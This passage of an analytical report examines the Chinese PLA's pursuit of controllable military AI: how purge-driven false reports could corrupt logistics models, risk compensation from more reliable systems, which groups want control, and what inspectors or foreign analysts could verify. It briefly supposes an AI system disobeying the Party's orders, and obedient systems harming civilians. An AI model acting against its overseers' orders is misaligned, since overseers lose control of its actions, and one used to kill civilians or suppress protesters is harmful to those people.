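The purges create a related problem that obedient AI cannot solve, because frightened officers may file false reports that end up in its data. If they report that 90% of their vehicles work when only 60% do, an obedient logistics model will plan to use vehicles that cannot move. Targeting systems that learn mainly from radar or cameras are less exposed to false reports. Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles that connected AI with the quality of its data, but none that connected the purges with such reports. Lim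 cannot tell whether PLA experts have missed the connection or are unable to publish it because it would put the blame on Xi.

Better alignment could also increase the danger to others through risk compensation. RAND warns that China would probably use more trustworthy AI for more important military tasks, where safer but still unreliable systems might start a crisis.

### Who wants control and who could check

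Two groups in China have asked for controllable military AI: party leaders, who want forces that obey them, and engineers and officers, who have written that they want systems they can explain, test and trust. The evidence for what the engineers and officers want is almost entirely their published writing, which is affected by censorship. No customer, insurer or court appears to have been involved, so if the PLA adopts alignment methods, it would count as doing so without outside pressure.

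The known commitments have reduced readiness only a little. The purges have reduced it far more, which is evidence that Xi will sacrifice readiness to control people. Nobody outside the PLA knows whether he would accept similar losses to control AI systems. A delayed weapon or a cancelled AI contract would be better evidence that he would.

The Party would suffer more than almost anyone if an AI system disobeyed its orders, because it could lose both its army and its power. An obedient system that killed foreign civilians or helped suppress protesters at home would harm the Party much less.

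The Party's discipline inspectors could examine a weapons program, but they would need technical skill as well as authority. Foreign analysts can read Chinese journals and procurement requests and watch exercises, which may show what the PLA wants and what it has fielded. They cannot see the PLA's test results, and Chinese court cases and legislative inquiries are unlikely to reveal them.
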